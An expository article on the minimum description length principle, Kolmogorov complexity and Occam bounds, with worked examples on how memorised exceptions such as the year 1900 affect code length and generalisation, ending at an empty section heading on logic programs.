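# Minimum description length and short programs as a pressure against memorised exceptions in learned code

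## Description length and the cost of an exception

The minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the hypothesis and the corrections for its errors. Statisticians have used it since the late 1970s, mostly to decide how complicated a model a given sample can support. It also applies to programs that a machine learns or writes from examples. Such a program can compute its outputs by a general rule or store them, and its accuracy on the examples often doesn't show which it does. MDL compares the two kinds of program by description length, measured in bits, and needs no new examples to do so.

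A small dataset might label each of the sixteen years from 1893 to 1908 with 1 if it was a leap year and 0 if it was not. The leap years were 1896, 1904 and 1908. A program that returns 1 whenever the year is divisible by 4, and 0 otherwise, gets fifteen labels right. It is wrong about 1900, because the Gregorian calendar omits the leap day in century years that are not divisible by 400. A second program, a lookup table that stores the label for each year, gets all sixteen right but has no entry for 1912, which the first program labels correctly.

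The year 1900 is an exception, a case that the general rule gets wrong and that must be stated separately. A program could keep the rule and list 1900 beside it, add a clause about centuries to the rule, or drop the rule and store the whole table. All three get the sixteen known years right, so accuracy on those years cannot decide between them. Comparing their lengths in bits can, and which one is shortest depends on the number of years.

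### Bits, codewords and probabilities

A description is a string of binary digits that a receiver can decode, and its length is the number of digits, in bits. The receiver has to know where one codeword stops and the next begins. Grünwald illustrates the difficulty in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with a code in which a is 0, b is 10 and c is 01. The string 010 could then mean a followed by b, or c followed by a. If c is 11 instead, every encoded string has only one reading, because no codeword is the beginning of another. Codes with this property are called prefix-free, and MDL theory uses only such codes.

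Prefix-free codewords use up room. Once 0 stands for a, no other codeword may start with 0, and half of all possible strings are gone. A two-digit codeword takes a quarter of them, and a codeword of L digits takes a share of 2^−L. The shares cannot sum to more than 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality, and this ties codes to probability distributions. A code that spends L(x) bits on x treats x as if it had probability 2^−L(x). In the other direction, for any distribution p there is a code with lengths

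L(x) = −log₂ p(x),

apart from the rounding to whole digits, which Grünwald neglects because it adds at most one bit to an entire message. An outcome with probability 1/2 costs one bit. At one in a thousand the cost is about ten bits, and an outcome that was all but certain costs almost nothing.

Few strings therefore have short descriptions. Under any code, at most a fraction 2^−k of the strings of a given length can shrink by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a run of fair coin tosses is below one in a million. Grünwald stresses that this holds only if someone fixes the code before seeing the data. Anyone who has already seen the data can devise a code that represents them by the single digit 1, but this compresses nothing because the codebook then has to contain the data.

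The plainest code for the sixteen leap-year labels uses one bit per label, or 16 bits in all. The years themselves need no bits if the sender and receiver already share the list of years and only the labels have to be sent. Sixteen bits is only enough for two typed characters, which is too short for any rule in an ordinary programming language. The table is therefore the shortest description of such a small data set, and MDL does not favour a rule. Rules start to shorten the description when they have more cases to cover.

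### The two-part code

A rule enters the message through a two-part code. The sender first states a hypothesis H, at a cost of L(H) bits, and then states whatever the receiver still needs in order to recover the data D exactly, at a cost of L(D|H) bits. MDL selects the H for which

L(H) + L(D|H)

is smallest. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present this as a transmission from Alice to Bob, where Bob already has the inputs and Alice must get the labels to him.

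When H assigns probabilities to the data, the natural length of the second part is −log₂ P(D|H). Grünwald argues that this is in a sense the only reasonable choice, because with any other, there are cases where MDL picks the wrong hypothesis however much data there is. When H is a program that outputs only a label, the second part is a list of corrections.

A standard illustration is curve fitting. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points with different x-values. It leaves no errors to describe, but it is in effect a lookup table, with as many coefficients as there are points, and each coefficient adds to L(H). A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors. The total description length of the curve and its errors is usually lowest for a curve of modest degree that misses most of the points by a little.

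The length L(H) is harder to define than L(D|H), because a hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another. For this reason Grünwald calls the two-part method "crude" MDL and contrasts it with a later, refined version, which replaces the two parts with one code for a whole family of hypotheses. The crude version is better suited to studying exceptions, though, because it counts their length separately.

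### Kolmogorov complexity, and why practical codes are weaker

The most general way to encode hypotheses is with a general-purpose programming language. A description of a string is then any program that prints the string and halts, and the length of the shortest such program in a fixed universal language is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second records fair coin tosses, and its shortest program is almost certainly a print statement containing the whole string. The third is also random, but only about a fifth of its digits are 1s, so a code built for that proportion needs about 0.72 bits per digit, or about 7,200 bits in total.

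No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Running all programs in order of length until one prints the string does not work, because some programs run forever and no general test can identify them in advance. Any other method would lead to a contradiction. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could return the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program, of say 11,000 bits, could call it on one string after another and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would itself be an 11,000-bit description of a string that supposedly has no description under a million bits. Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on its complexity, but no general method can show that no shorter program exists.

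Practical MDL gives up the universal language for this reason, and also because the choice of language can affect the result on small data sets. Grünwald describes the compromise as a code weak enough that one can always find the shortest description it allows, but rich enough to capture the regularities one expects in the problem. Such codes can be based on polynomials or on Markov chains, models in which each symbol depends only on the last few. Regularities that the code cannot capture look like noise. For example, a code built from short-memory Markov chains would barely compress the digits of π, although a short program generates them.

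These ideas have two separate origins. Ray Solomonoff in 1964, Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1969 independently arrived at the shortest-program measure, though only Solomonoff wanted a theory of inductive inference. Chris Wallace did not know of that work and began with the practical problem of sorting objects into classes. In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) treated a classification as a compact way to encode the objects' attributes, so classes are worth having if they shorten the description of their members. Their program SNOB ran on the University of Sydney's KDF 9 computer, and its first results agreed well with conventional taxonomy.

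Wallace's approach became known as minimum message length. *A General Objective for Inductive Inference* (Wallace and Georgeff, 1983) gave it a general form, in which an explanation consists of one binary string for the theory and another for the fit between theory and data, and the theory with the shortest total length is preferred. The method is Bayesian because the length of the first string expresses a prior belief about how probable the theory is.

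Jorma Rissanen drew on Kolmogorov's paper and Hirotugu Akaike's work on model selection. Grünwald and Roos (2020), in *Minimum description length revisited*, credit his 1978 paper "Modeling by the Shortest Data Description" with the name MDL and the first analysis of the two-part code for parametric models. Rissanen did not want to assume that any of the hypotheses was true, or even that a true distribution existed. The principle soon reached machine learning, where Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, used it to build classifiers from examples.

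### A thousand cases and a 60-bit rule

Suppose there are 1,000 cases with binary labels, and Bob has the inputs. Listing every label takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that a 60-bit rule gets all but k of the labels right. (Sixty bits can hold only seven or eight typed characters, so the rule must be written in a compact language with short codewords for common operations.) Alice sends the rule, the number of exceptions, and their positions. Bob runs the rule on the inputs and flips the labels at those positions. The positions are enough because the labels are binary; with ten possible labels, Alice would also have to send the correct label for each exception, which takes another log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits.

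The number of exceptions lies between 0 and 1,000. That makes 1,001 possibilities, and a fixed-length code for them takes log₂ 1001 bits, or 10.0. Grünwald encodes counts in the same way when he describes a Markov chain. For the positions Alice could send k separate numbers of about 10 bits each, but that would also tell Bob in which order she had listed them, which is of no use to him. There are C(1000, k) ways to choose k positions out of 1,000. She numbers these sets in advance and sends the number of the right one, for log₂ C(1000, k) bits. The whole message costs

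60 + log₂ 1001 + log₂ C(1000, k).

| Exceptions k | Bits for positions | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 79.9 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 88.9 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 97.3 |
| 10 | 77.8 | 147.8 |
| 100 | 464.4 | 534.4 |
| 500 | 994.7 | 1,064.7 |

With three exceptions the total is about 97 bits, a tenth of the cost of the full list.

Now suppose that the three exceptions have something in common, as 1700, 1800 and 1900 do in the calendar, and that a further clause of 25 bits gets all three right without making any other case wrong. The hypothesis grows to 85 bits. Alice still needs 10.0 bits to say that there are no exceptions, but she no longer needs the 27.3 bits that gave their positions. The total is 95.0 bits, 2.3 fewer than before.

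With only one exception, the message is 79.9 bits long without the clause and 95.0 with it, so the exception stays on the list. Two exceptions would also stay on the list, since the message without the clause would be 88.9 bits. If the clause corrected the three exceptions but introduced an error in one case that the old rule had right, the message would be 104.9 bits, longer than the plain rule with its three exceptions.

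Each additional exception takes fewer bits to encode. The first takes 10.0 bits for its position, the second adds 9.0, the third 8.4 and the hundredth only 3.2, because one more error is less surprising in a long list. A clause that removes a single exception from a list of a hundred would therefore have to fit into three bits to shorten the message. At around 350 exceptions, the rule and its corrections together reach 1,000 bits, the same length as the labels Alice could send instead. If the rule fails half the time, using it makes her message at least 60 bits longer than sending the labels alone.

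Whether a clause shortens the description also depends on the amount of data. Suppose exceptions occur at a steady rate of three per thousand cases. The first 333 cases contain one exception, and recording its position takes 8.4 bits, so using a 25-bit clause instead would make the description longer. At 1,000 cases, the clause is slightly shorter than the list of positions. At 10,000 cases, listing the positions of the thirty exceptions would take about 291 bits, while the clause still takes 25. This illustrates Grünwald's general point that MDL favours simple hypotheses but may select more complex ones as data accumulate.

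The 2.3-bit margin is small and depends on details of the code. Grünwald also gives a code for whole numbers that uses 2 log₂ m + 1 bits for the number m, so small numbers take fewer bits. If Alice uses it for k + 1, she needs 5 bits to state that there are three exceptions, 3 bits for one and 1 bit for none. With three exceptions, the full description then takes 92.3 bits without the clause and 86.0 with it. With one exception, it takes 73.0 bits without the clause and 86.0 with it. As before, the clause shortens the description for three exceptions but not for one, and the saving for three is now 6.3 bits.

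A code length is the negative logarithm of a probability, so these margins can be converted to odds. In the original code, the 2.3-bit margin with three exceptions gives odds of about five to one in favour of the clause. With one exception, the 15-bit margin gives odds of more than 30,000 to one against it. A follower of Wallace can read these as odds between two theories, since the code expresses prior beliefs. On Rissanen's view, the margins show only which description compresses the data better.

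The calculation allows exceptions, but each one adds bits to the description. An exception stays as long as no change to the rule would remove it by adding fewer bits. A description can therefore contain memorised items and still consist mainly of a rule. The philosopher David Freeborn (2026) uses a related test in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Following Daniel Dennett, he calls a pattern real when some finite description of it compresses the data better than brute enumeration and also supports predictions clearly better than chance. On this account, a system that merely memorises its training data achieves no genuine compression. The rule with three exceptions easily meets the compression half of the test, at 97 bits against 1,000.

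An exception also takes the same number of bits to encode whatever its cause. A clerk's typing error in one label takes 10 bits, and so does a true irregularity like the year 1900. Rissanen was content with this. Grünwald reports his view that noise is just the bits that remain once the model is given, and that we can never rule out a different model under which the same data are regular.

### Program brevity is a different criterion

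Program brevity is L(H) alone. It is useless as a guide by itself, because the shortest program, something like "return 0", would be chosen whatever the data are. Anyone who wants short programs therefore also requires them to fit the data, often by reproducing every known case exactly. This requirement sets L(D|H) to zero, so any exceptions have to be written into the program as hard-coded outputs for particular inputs.

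In principle, the move doesn't have to change any totals. If the programming language had a built-in exception list as compact as Alice's, the 37.3 bits for the count and positions of three exceptions would be part of the program, and the total would still be 97.3 bits. Kolmogorov complexity works this way, since a single program has to print everything, and that is how it can serve as the ideal form of MDL.

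Ordinary programming languages need more bits to state an exception. A hard-coded case needs a test, a constant and a return value. If these take 30 bits together, a single exception brings the exact program to 90 bits, which is longer than the 85-bit program with the general clause. In the two-part code, listing the same exception was 15 bits shorter than adding the clause. Requiring an exact fit in a wordy language therefore favours general clauses more strongly. This is welcome if the exception was 1900, but if it was a typing error, the clause may give wrong answers on new cases that the plain rule would have got right.

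Some scoring rules lie between the two, such as program length plus a fixed penalty for each wrong case. This amounts to a two-part code that uses the same number of bits for every exception. It doesn't account for common exceptions taking fewer bits to encode, but with a penalty of around 10 bits it gives the same results as Alice's code for one exception and for three. With a very high penalty, the rule requires an exact fit.

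The two criteria also produce different programs. A two-part message gives Bob a 60-bit rule and a separate list of corrections to old data. He doesn't need the corrections when he applies the rule to new inputs. A program that had to fit every case exactly still contains its hard-coded lines when it runs on new inputs. Those lines do no harm if the old inputs never recur, and if one does, they give the right answer, provided the original label was right.

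### The prequential code

A 60-bit rule is easy to state, but the weights of a neural network are not, and the length of a two-part code for them depends heavily on how finely each number is rounded. With the prequential code, Alice avoids this problem by never sending H. She and Bob agree beforehand on a learning procedure, including the starting model. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the starting model's probabilities. Both then train on that label in the same way, and she sends the second label in a code based on the updated model, and so on through the data. The total length is the sum, over all cases, of −log₂ of the probability that the model trained on the earlier cases assigns to the next label. In the version that Yang and colleagues use for networks, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and she and Bob share the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser. By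 the end Bob can rebuild the trained network, although Alice never sent him any weights. The code's regret is the number of bits by which its total length exceeds the length of the same labels encoded with the final network. Yang and colleagues treat this regret as the counterpart of L(H).

The thousand cases can be sent with a mixed code of this kind. Alice states the 60-bit rule as before and then sends, case by case, whether the rule holds, using a running estimate of the error rate instead of a count. The plain frequency of past errors would give the first exception a probability of zero and so an infinite code length. Grünwald and Roos suggest a smoothed estimate in which, after e errors in m cases, the probability of an error on the next is (e + ½)/(m + 1). An exception then takes 7.7 bits after 100 clean cases and 10.8 bits after 900, but the total for all the cases does not depend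 on the order. Three exceptions in 1,000 cases take 34.8 bits, for a total of 94.8, and the 25-bit clause reduces this to 90.8. With one exception the total is 76.8, and the clause would raise it to 90.8. As before, the clause is worth adding for three exceptions but not for one. The two kinds of code do not always agree, however. Grünwald and de Rooij found in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* that codes built on the plain maximum-likelihood estimate can behave quite differently from two-part codes when the data come from outside the family of models.

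Alice encodes each case before the model has trained on it, so an exception adds its full surprisal to the length of the message. Memorising the case afterwards shortens the message only if the same case, or one like it, comes up again.

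## Why shorter programs should predict better, and on what conditions

A rule with three exceptions describes the thousand known cases in 97 bits instead of 1,000, but that alone doesn't imply that the rule will be right about the next case. The usual argument that it probably will be is based on counting. There are few short programs, so it is unlikely that any bad one among them would fit a thousand cases by chance. *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) turned this argument into a theorem about PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a model Leslie Valiant had proposed three years earlier. In this model, a learner receives random labelled cases and must, with high probability, return a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small fraction of new ones.

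### The Occam bound

Kearns and Vazirani, in the chapter "Occam's Razor" of their 1994 textbook, give a short proof. Suppose some source supplies cases independently of one another, and call a program bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of that source's cases wrong. A particular bad program gets one random case right with probability below 1 − ε, and m random cases with probability below

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

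If the program errs 7.2% of the time, its chance of getting through 1,000 cases without a mistake is less than one in 10^31.

The learner chooses its program after seeing the cases, though, and may have had a great many to choose from. There are at most 2^L programs of L bits. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events are related. So the chance that any bad L-bit program fits all m cases is at most 2^L e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

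ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit program that fits all m cases has an error rate no higher than this bound. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 7.2% for a 100-bit program. For a 1,000-bit lookup table it is 69.6%, which is no useful guarantee because a coin toss is wrong only half the time. The step to e^(−εm) is loose when ε is large, but without it the table's bound is 50.1%, still no better than a coin toss. One bit per case also understates the table's length. Kearns and Vazirani count n + 1 bits per stored example for n-bit inputs, because a table that runs on new inputs has to contain the old ones.

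The derivation fixed L in advance, but Kraft's inequality removes that restriction. If each program h of length L(h) is allowed a failure probability of δ · 2^−L(h), these probabilities add up to at most δ in a prefix-free code. The formula therefore holds for programs of every length at once, each with its own L.

With 1,000 cases, each bit of program length adds about 0.07 percentage points to the bound on the program's error, so a hard-coded exception of 30 bits adds 2.1 points. The exception barely changes the actual error, because it affects the answer for only one input. But a learner that can add exceptions freely can fit the cases with many more programs, so a fit is weaker evidence that the program is right.

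### How many exceptions a learner can afford

Blumer and colleagues allowed hypotheses longer than the shortest one, which is often too hard to compute. An Occam algorithm, in the version that Kearns and Vazirani use, returns a hypothesis that fits all m cases and whose length grows no faster than m^β, for some β below 1. The length may also depend on the size of the inputs and of the true rule. The error bound divides this length by m, so it approaches zero as m grows. As β approaches 1, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows without limit.

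Any class of rules with an Occam algorithm is therefore learnable in Valiant's sense. Board and Pitt (1992), in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, proved the converse for many classes using exception lists. They call a class closed under exception lists if an efficient procedure can take any hypothesis in the class and any finite set of inputs, and return another hypothesis in the class that gives the opposite answer on those inputs and the same answer on all others. Programs have this property because one can always add another "if" at the top. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, lists decision trees, decision lists, Boolean formulas and circuits, and finite automata as other classes with the property.

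The construction takes an ordinary PAC learner and turns it into an Occam algorithm:

1. Run the learner on cases drawn at random from the sample, and ask for an error of at most ε = m^(−1/(k+1)). The constant k reflects how fast the learner's output can lengthen as ε shrinks.
2. List the cases in the sample that the resulting hypothesis gets wrong.
3. Patch those cases into the hypothesis as exceptions.

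The patched hypothesis fits the whole sample. It has at most εm exceptions, which is m^(k/(k+1)), and the underlying hypothesis grows at the same rate, so their combined size grows more slowly than m. With k = 1, a sample of 10,000 allows up to 100 exceptions, and a sample of a million allows up to 1,000. The number of hard-coded cases can keep rising as long as their share of the data falls towards zero. Board and Pitt interpret the result as an equivalence, for many classes, between PAC learnability and data compression.

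In their version, the complexity of the output could grow as the required confidence increased, which the definition of Blumer and colleagues did not permit. Keinath-Esmail fixed this with a construction whose output complexity does not depend on the confidence parameter δ, so the equivalence also holds for the original definition.

The exceptions in this construction do not improve prediction. The learner's hypothesis was already accurate before step 3, and the list only makes it fit the sample exactly. Keinath-Esmail shows that if an exact fit is not required, every PAC learner is already an approximate Occam algorithm without a list of exceptions.

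Insisting on an exact fit can weaken the guarantee. Kearns and Vazirani give the example of learning a conjunction, a rule that is true only when all of s conditions hold. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most remaining negative cases, and each step removes at least a fraction 1/s of them. With m training cases, excluding every negative takes up to about s ln m conditions. For a target error of ε, the algorithm can stop once fewer than εm/2 negatives remain, which takes up to about s ln(2/ε) conditions. For a true rule of five conditions, 1,000 cases and a target error of 10%, that is 15 conditions instead of 35, and the other 20 would exclude fewer than 50 remaining negatives.

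### Weighting every program at once

Solomonoff's theory of 1964 does not choose a single program. It gives each program p the weight 2^−L(p) and assigns to a sequence x the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−L(p).

Solomonoff's prior, M, gives a sequence the total weight of the programs that output it, where a program of n bits has weight 2^-n. To predict the next symbol, one compares M for the possible continuations. A hard-coded exception of 30 bits divides a program's weight by 2^30, or about a billion. Suppose two programs agree on all the leap-year labels so far, but one has an extra 30-bit line that reverses the answer for 1912. That program has about a billionth of the other's weight, so it hardly affects the prediction for 1912.

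Once an exception has occurred, the plain 60-bit program has printed a wrong label and drops out. Hard-coding that one case brings the rule to 90 bits. The program with the general clause is 85 bits long, so it gets 2^5 = 32 times the weight. This is the exact-fit comparison again, except that the prediction combines all the surviving programs by weight instead of using only the shortest.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total expected error of such predictions is bounded. Suppose a computable probability distribution μ generates a binary sequence, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for μ. At each step, take the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ assign to the next symbol being 1. The expected sum of these squares over an infinite sequence is at most (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

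If the sequence follows a fixed rule without any randomness and an L-bit program prints it, M gives every initial stretch of it a weight of at least 2^−L. Encoding the sequence with M's predictions therefore takes at most L bits in total, however long the sequence becomes. Each time the predictor predicts the wrong symbol, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so encoding that symbol takes at least one bit. The predictor therefore makes at most L mistakes, which is 60 for the 60-bit rule and 90 for the rule with one hard-coded case.

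Unlike the Occam bound, this result holds even when the cases are not independent. But no program can compute M, for the same reason that none can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

### Separating the rule from the noise

Kolmogorov proposed a way to say how much of a description is regularity and how much is accident. Instead of describing a string x directly, one first describes a finite set S that contains x, and then picks x out of the set, which takes log₂|S| bits. The structure function records how small that second number can get when the description of the set may use at most α bits:

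h(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }.

As the budget α grows, h(α) falls. While the extra bits express real regularities, each one lowers h(α) by more than one bit. Once only accidents remain, each extra bit lowers it by just one, and the total α + h(α) stops falling. The first set at which this happens captures the regularity in x, and the choice of x within that set is noise.

The thousand-case example supplies a few points for such a curve, using its restricted code in place of the universal language.

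| Set of label strings | Bits for the set | log₂ of its size | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All strings of 1,000 labels | about 0 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Strings that depart from the rule in exactly three places | 70.0 | 27.3 | 97.3 |
| The one string with those three places listed | 97.3 | 0 | 97.3 |
| The one string that the rule and the clause produce | 95.0 | 0 | 95.0 |

The first 70 bits remove nearly 973 bits. Listing the three places takes another 27.3 bits and removes exactly as many, so without a clause the exceptions count as noise. The 25-bit clause removes the same 27.3 bits using 2.3 fewer, so when it is available the exceptions belong to the regular part. Nobody can compute the true curve, which is defined over all programs.

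### The choice of language

All of these lengths depend on the language, though the invariance theorem limits this dependence for Kolmogorov complexity. For any two universal languages A and B, a string's shortest program in A is at most c bits longer than its shortest program in B, where c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A. Because c does not depend on the string, it hardly matters with enough data.

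With a thousand cases, the choice of language can matter a great deal. Given any ordinary programming language and a particular 1,000-bit lookup table, we can define a new language in which the program 1 stands for that table and every other program is an old program with a 0 in front. The new language is still universal, and the table now takes one bit. The invariance theorem permits this because an interpreter for the new language has to contain the table, so the theorem's constant c is around 1,000 bits.

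The Occam bound still holds in the contrived language, provided someone fixed the language before the labels arrived. If the one-bit table then matches all 1,000 labels, its error is at most 0.4%, and one should believe it, since somebody evidently knew the labels in advance. The bound does not hold if the language was built around the table after the labels arrived, just as the one-digit code for data already seen compressed nothing.

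Even when the language is chosen fairly, the choice affects which programs are short. If the standard library includes a calendar, a program needs no extra code to handle the year 1900, while in a bare language it needs a hard-coded exception or another clause. Quinlan and Rivest acknowledge that the encoding reflects one's prior probabilities for theories and data. The bound is valid for any prior chosen beforehand, but it is low only if that prior gave substantial probability to a hypothesis that fits the data. On small data sets, a sensible check is to repeat the comparison in another reasonable language, as with the second code for the exception count earlier.

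### Whether simplicity does the work

Another objection is that the theorem, though correct, has little to do with simplicity. Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), doubts that such results explain Occam's razor. The derivation supports him, because it uses only the number of candidate programs. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we choose 2^100 programs at random from those that are a million bits long, and commit to searching only among these. If one of them fits 1,000 cases, the union bound gives it the same 7.2% as a 100-bit program, even though nobody would call it simple.

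A defender of MDL can answer that the agreed code needs only 100 bits to pick out one of these programs, so their description length is 100 bits, however long their source code is. This is right, but description length in this sense differs from what most people mean by the length of a program. The theorem does not imply that short Python programs are more often true than long ones. It covers short Python programs because there are few of them, and whether any of them will fit the data is an empirical question.

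The bound also gives a guarantee only for short hypotheses, and it does not show that long ones predict badly. Averages of hundreds of decision trees often predict better than the best single tree, although they take far more bits to write down. PAC-Bayes bounds, a later, related kind that researchers have computed for real networks, can sometimes give useful guarantees where a plain count of the stored bits cannot.

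In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, the philosopher Kevin Kelly (2005) calls the textbook defences of simplicity "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". He asks how a fixed preference for simple theories could help anyone find a truth that may be complex. He argues that it limits how often an inquirer must change their mind before reaching the truth. That would justify starting with the plain rule and adding exceptions when the data require them, without assuming that the world is simple.

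### When every available model is wrong

The original Occam bound requires a perfect fit. Sakakibara's *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* notes that the early results depend strongly on noise-free cases, and extends them to noisy ones. MDL's two-part code can handle noise by listing the errors, but Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that this can fail, even with unlimited data.

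They analysed a two-part code very close to Alice's, with a classifier as the rule. Their example has one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones, each of which reads its own yes-or-no feature of the input. Every bad classifier gets the easy cases right but does no better than a coin toss on the hard ones.

Suppose the good classifier has an error rate of 20% and the bad ones 30%, so that 60% of cases are hard. Among 1,000 cases, the good classifier makes about 200 errors, and stating their positions takes about 717 bits. About 600 of the cases are hard, and one of the first 2^600 bad classifiers probably gets them all right by chance. A code that uses little more than log₂ k bits for the kth classifier can name this one in a little over 600 bits. It has no exceptions to state, so MDL selects it over the good classifier, although it will be wrong on 30% of new cases. Its number in the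 list is in effect a lookup table for the hard cases, stored in L(H) instead of L(D|H).

More data doesn't help, because both lengths grow in proportion to the sample and a new lucky classifier is always available. In Grünwald and Langford's worst case, the best classifier has an error of 20% and MDL selects one with an error close to 36%. The error rate of full Bayesian prediction, which averages over classifiers, also stays well above that of the best classifier.

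The failure here comes from the code for errors, which treats errors as equally likely on every case. The cases actually differ in difficulty, so no classifier combined with a constant error rate describes the source correctly. If one did, a classical theorem would guarantee that Bayesian inference finds it. Grünwald and Langford state that their example also needs a set of classifiers rich enough to produce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of inputs, and a code that uses few bits for classifiers far down the list. Using more bits for those classifiers reduces the possible damage, but with the codes Grünwald and Langford consider, some damage remains possible when the best error rate is low.

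Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, a coin toss decides whether a data point is exactly (0, 0) or has a random x and a y that scatters around zero. The best prediction is the flat line y = 0, and half the points lie exactly on it. The models assume equal noise everywhere. With 100 points and polynomials up to degree 50, standard Bayesian averaging fitted a wavy curve, but it did well when trained only on the scattered points. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to find out whether such failures occur in real data.

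There are two remedies, and both demand more evidence before they accept a longer hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford prove that a learner will approach the best available error rate if it minimises a different sum, which for a program of L bits is

error rate on the sample + √((L ln 2 + ln m) / 2m).

For the 60-bit rule with three exceptions per thousand cases, this criterion adopts the 25-bit clause only after about 68,000 cases, whereas the two-part code adopted it at 1,000. Grünwald and van Ommen instead multiply the log-likelihood by a learning rate η, which their SafeBayes method estimates from the data. In the polynomial experiment, the estimate was about 0.4. At that rate, each bit of L(D|H) would count as 0.4 of a bit, and the 27.3 bits for three exceptions would shrink to 10.9, less than the 25 bits the clause requires. In their experiments, SafeBayes was much better than standard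 Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. But the clause is correct in the calendar example, so a learner with either safeguard would get century years wrong for longer.

### New cases from another source

The error rate in the Occam bound is measured on cases from the same source as the sample. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a contribution to the philosophical debate about these theorems, describes their setting as constrained, with noiseless samples and independent, identically distributed cases. If new cases come from a different source, the bound does not apply to them, however short the program.

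The leap-year rule shows how completely a preference for short programs can fail. "Divisible by 4" is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year among them, 2000, is divisible by 400. A learner could draw any number of cases from those years and never meet an exception. The short rule would have a perfect record and an error bound close to zero, but it would still be wrong about 2100, 2200 and 2300. No measure of program length could have revealed this error, because the clause about centuries would have added bits and corrected nothing in the sample.

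A weaker guarantee still holds if no kind of case is more than r times as common in the new source as in the old one. The error rate can then grow at most r-fold, so for r = 3, 7.2% becomes at most 21.6%. No such r exists for the calendar, because the new source contains years that never appear in the old one.

Solomonoff's bound covers a change of source differently, since it applies to one long sequence and requires only that a computable process generate it. A change partway through the sequence is part of that process, and the bits needed to describe it add to K(μ). The predictor may be wrong about 2100, and about some later century years, before the clause gains enough weight. The theorem puts a fixed limit on the total of these mistakes but does not show when they will occur.

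## Program synthesisers that score candidates by length

A program synthesiser takes example inputs with their correct outputs and searches for a program that maps one to the other. Microsoft Excel's FlashFill, for example, completes a column of text after the user fills in a few rows. Suppose the user turns "Ada Lovelace" into "A. Lovelace" and "Alan Turing" into "A. Turing". The intended program takes the first letter of the first name, adds a full stop and a space, and copies the surname. A lookup table with one branch per example also gets both rows right, but it has no output for "Grace Hopper".

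A program with one branch per example can fit any set of examples that don't contradict each other. If a synthesiser accepts the first program that fits, only its language and search order can keep it from returning such a program. A designer can leave branches and constants out of the language, so that it can't express a lookup table, or make the search try short programs first. Neither measure helps with a mistyped example if the synthesiser still has to fit every example exactly. Several synthesisers score a program by adding its length to a penalty for its errors, and their results depend heavily on how much extra length they accept to remove one error.

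### Decision trees

A decision tree is a program that consists entirely of branches. It tests one attribute of a case, follows the branch for the value it finds, and repeats until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. A large enough tree can give every training case its own leaf. Quinlan and Rivest therefore scored a tree by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to list the exceptions in each leaf.

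Their small example is a table of fourteen Saturday mornings, described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Nine are suitable for an unspecified activity and five are not. Their code uses one bit per node to mark it as a test or a leaf, one more bit per leaf for its default class, and log₂ of the number of attributes still available for each test. It also encodes the number and positions of the exceptions in each leaf, as in Alice's message.

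| Tree | Bits for the tree | Bits for exceptions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One leaf, always "suitable" | 2.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| One test, on humidity | 7.0 | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| Three tests, no errors | 18.2 | 5.6 | 23.8 |

The errorless tree still needs 5.6 bits to encode the fact that its five leaves have no exceptions. Sending the fourteen labels directly takes 14 bits, fewer than using any of the trees. Quinlan and Rivest conclude that no tree containing a test shortens the description of this data, and that the best guess for a new morning is "suitable", regardless of the weather.

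They also consider using the row number as an attribute. Testing it sends each morning to its own leaf, which makes the tree a lookup table. Many earlier methods chose the attributes that separated the classes most cleanly, so these methods tended to favour attributes with many values, such as the row number, which separates the classes perfectly. Under the description-length score, the fourteen leaves alone take 28 bits, twice as many as the labels they store.

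On six larger data sets, Quinlan and Rivest compared their trees with those of C4, one of the best methods of the time. Their trees were usually smaller, and on two data sets they were probably too small. On Endgame, the MDL tree had 15 leaves and an error rate of 17.9% on new cases, while the C4 trees averaged 63 leaves and 13.6%. On Prob-Disj, the MDL tree's error rate was 20.5% and C4's was 14.9%. Quinlan and Rivest suspected that their code for trees used more bits than necessary, which would penalise every test too heavily. When they counted each bit of exceptions twice, the trees grew to 35 and 45 leaves, and the error rates fell to 11.5% and 13.5%, better than C4 on both. Counting exceptions eight times did not consistently improve the results further. They admitted having little theory to justify any weight other than 1.

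### Logic programs that count literals and errors

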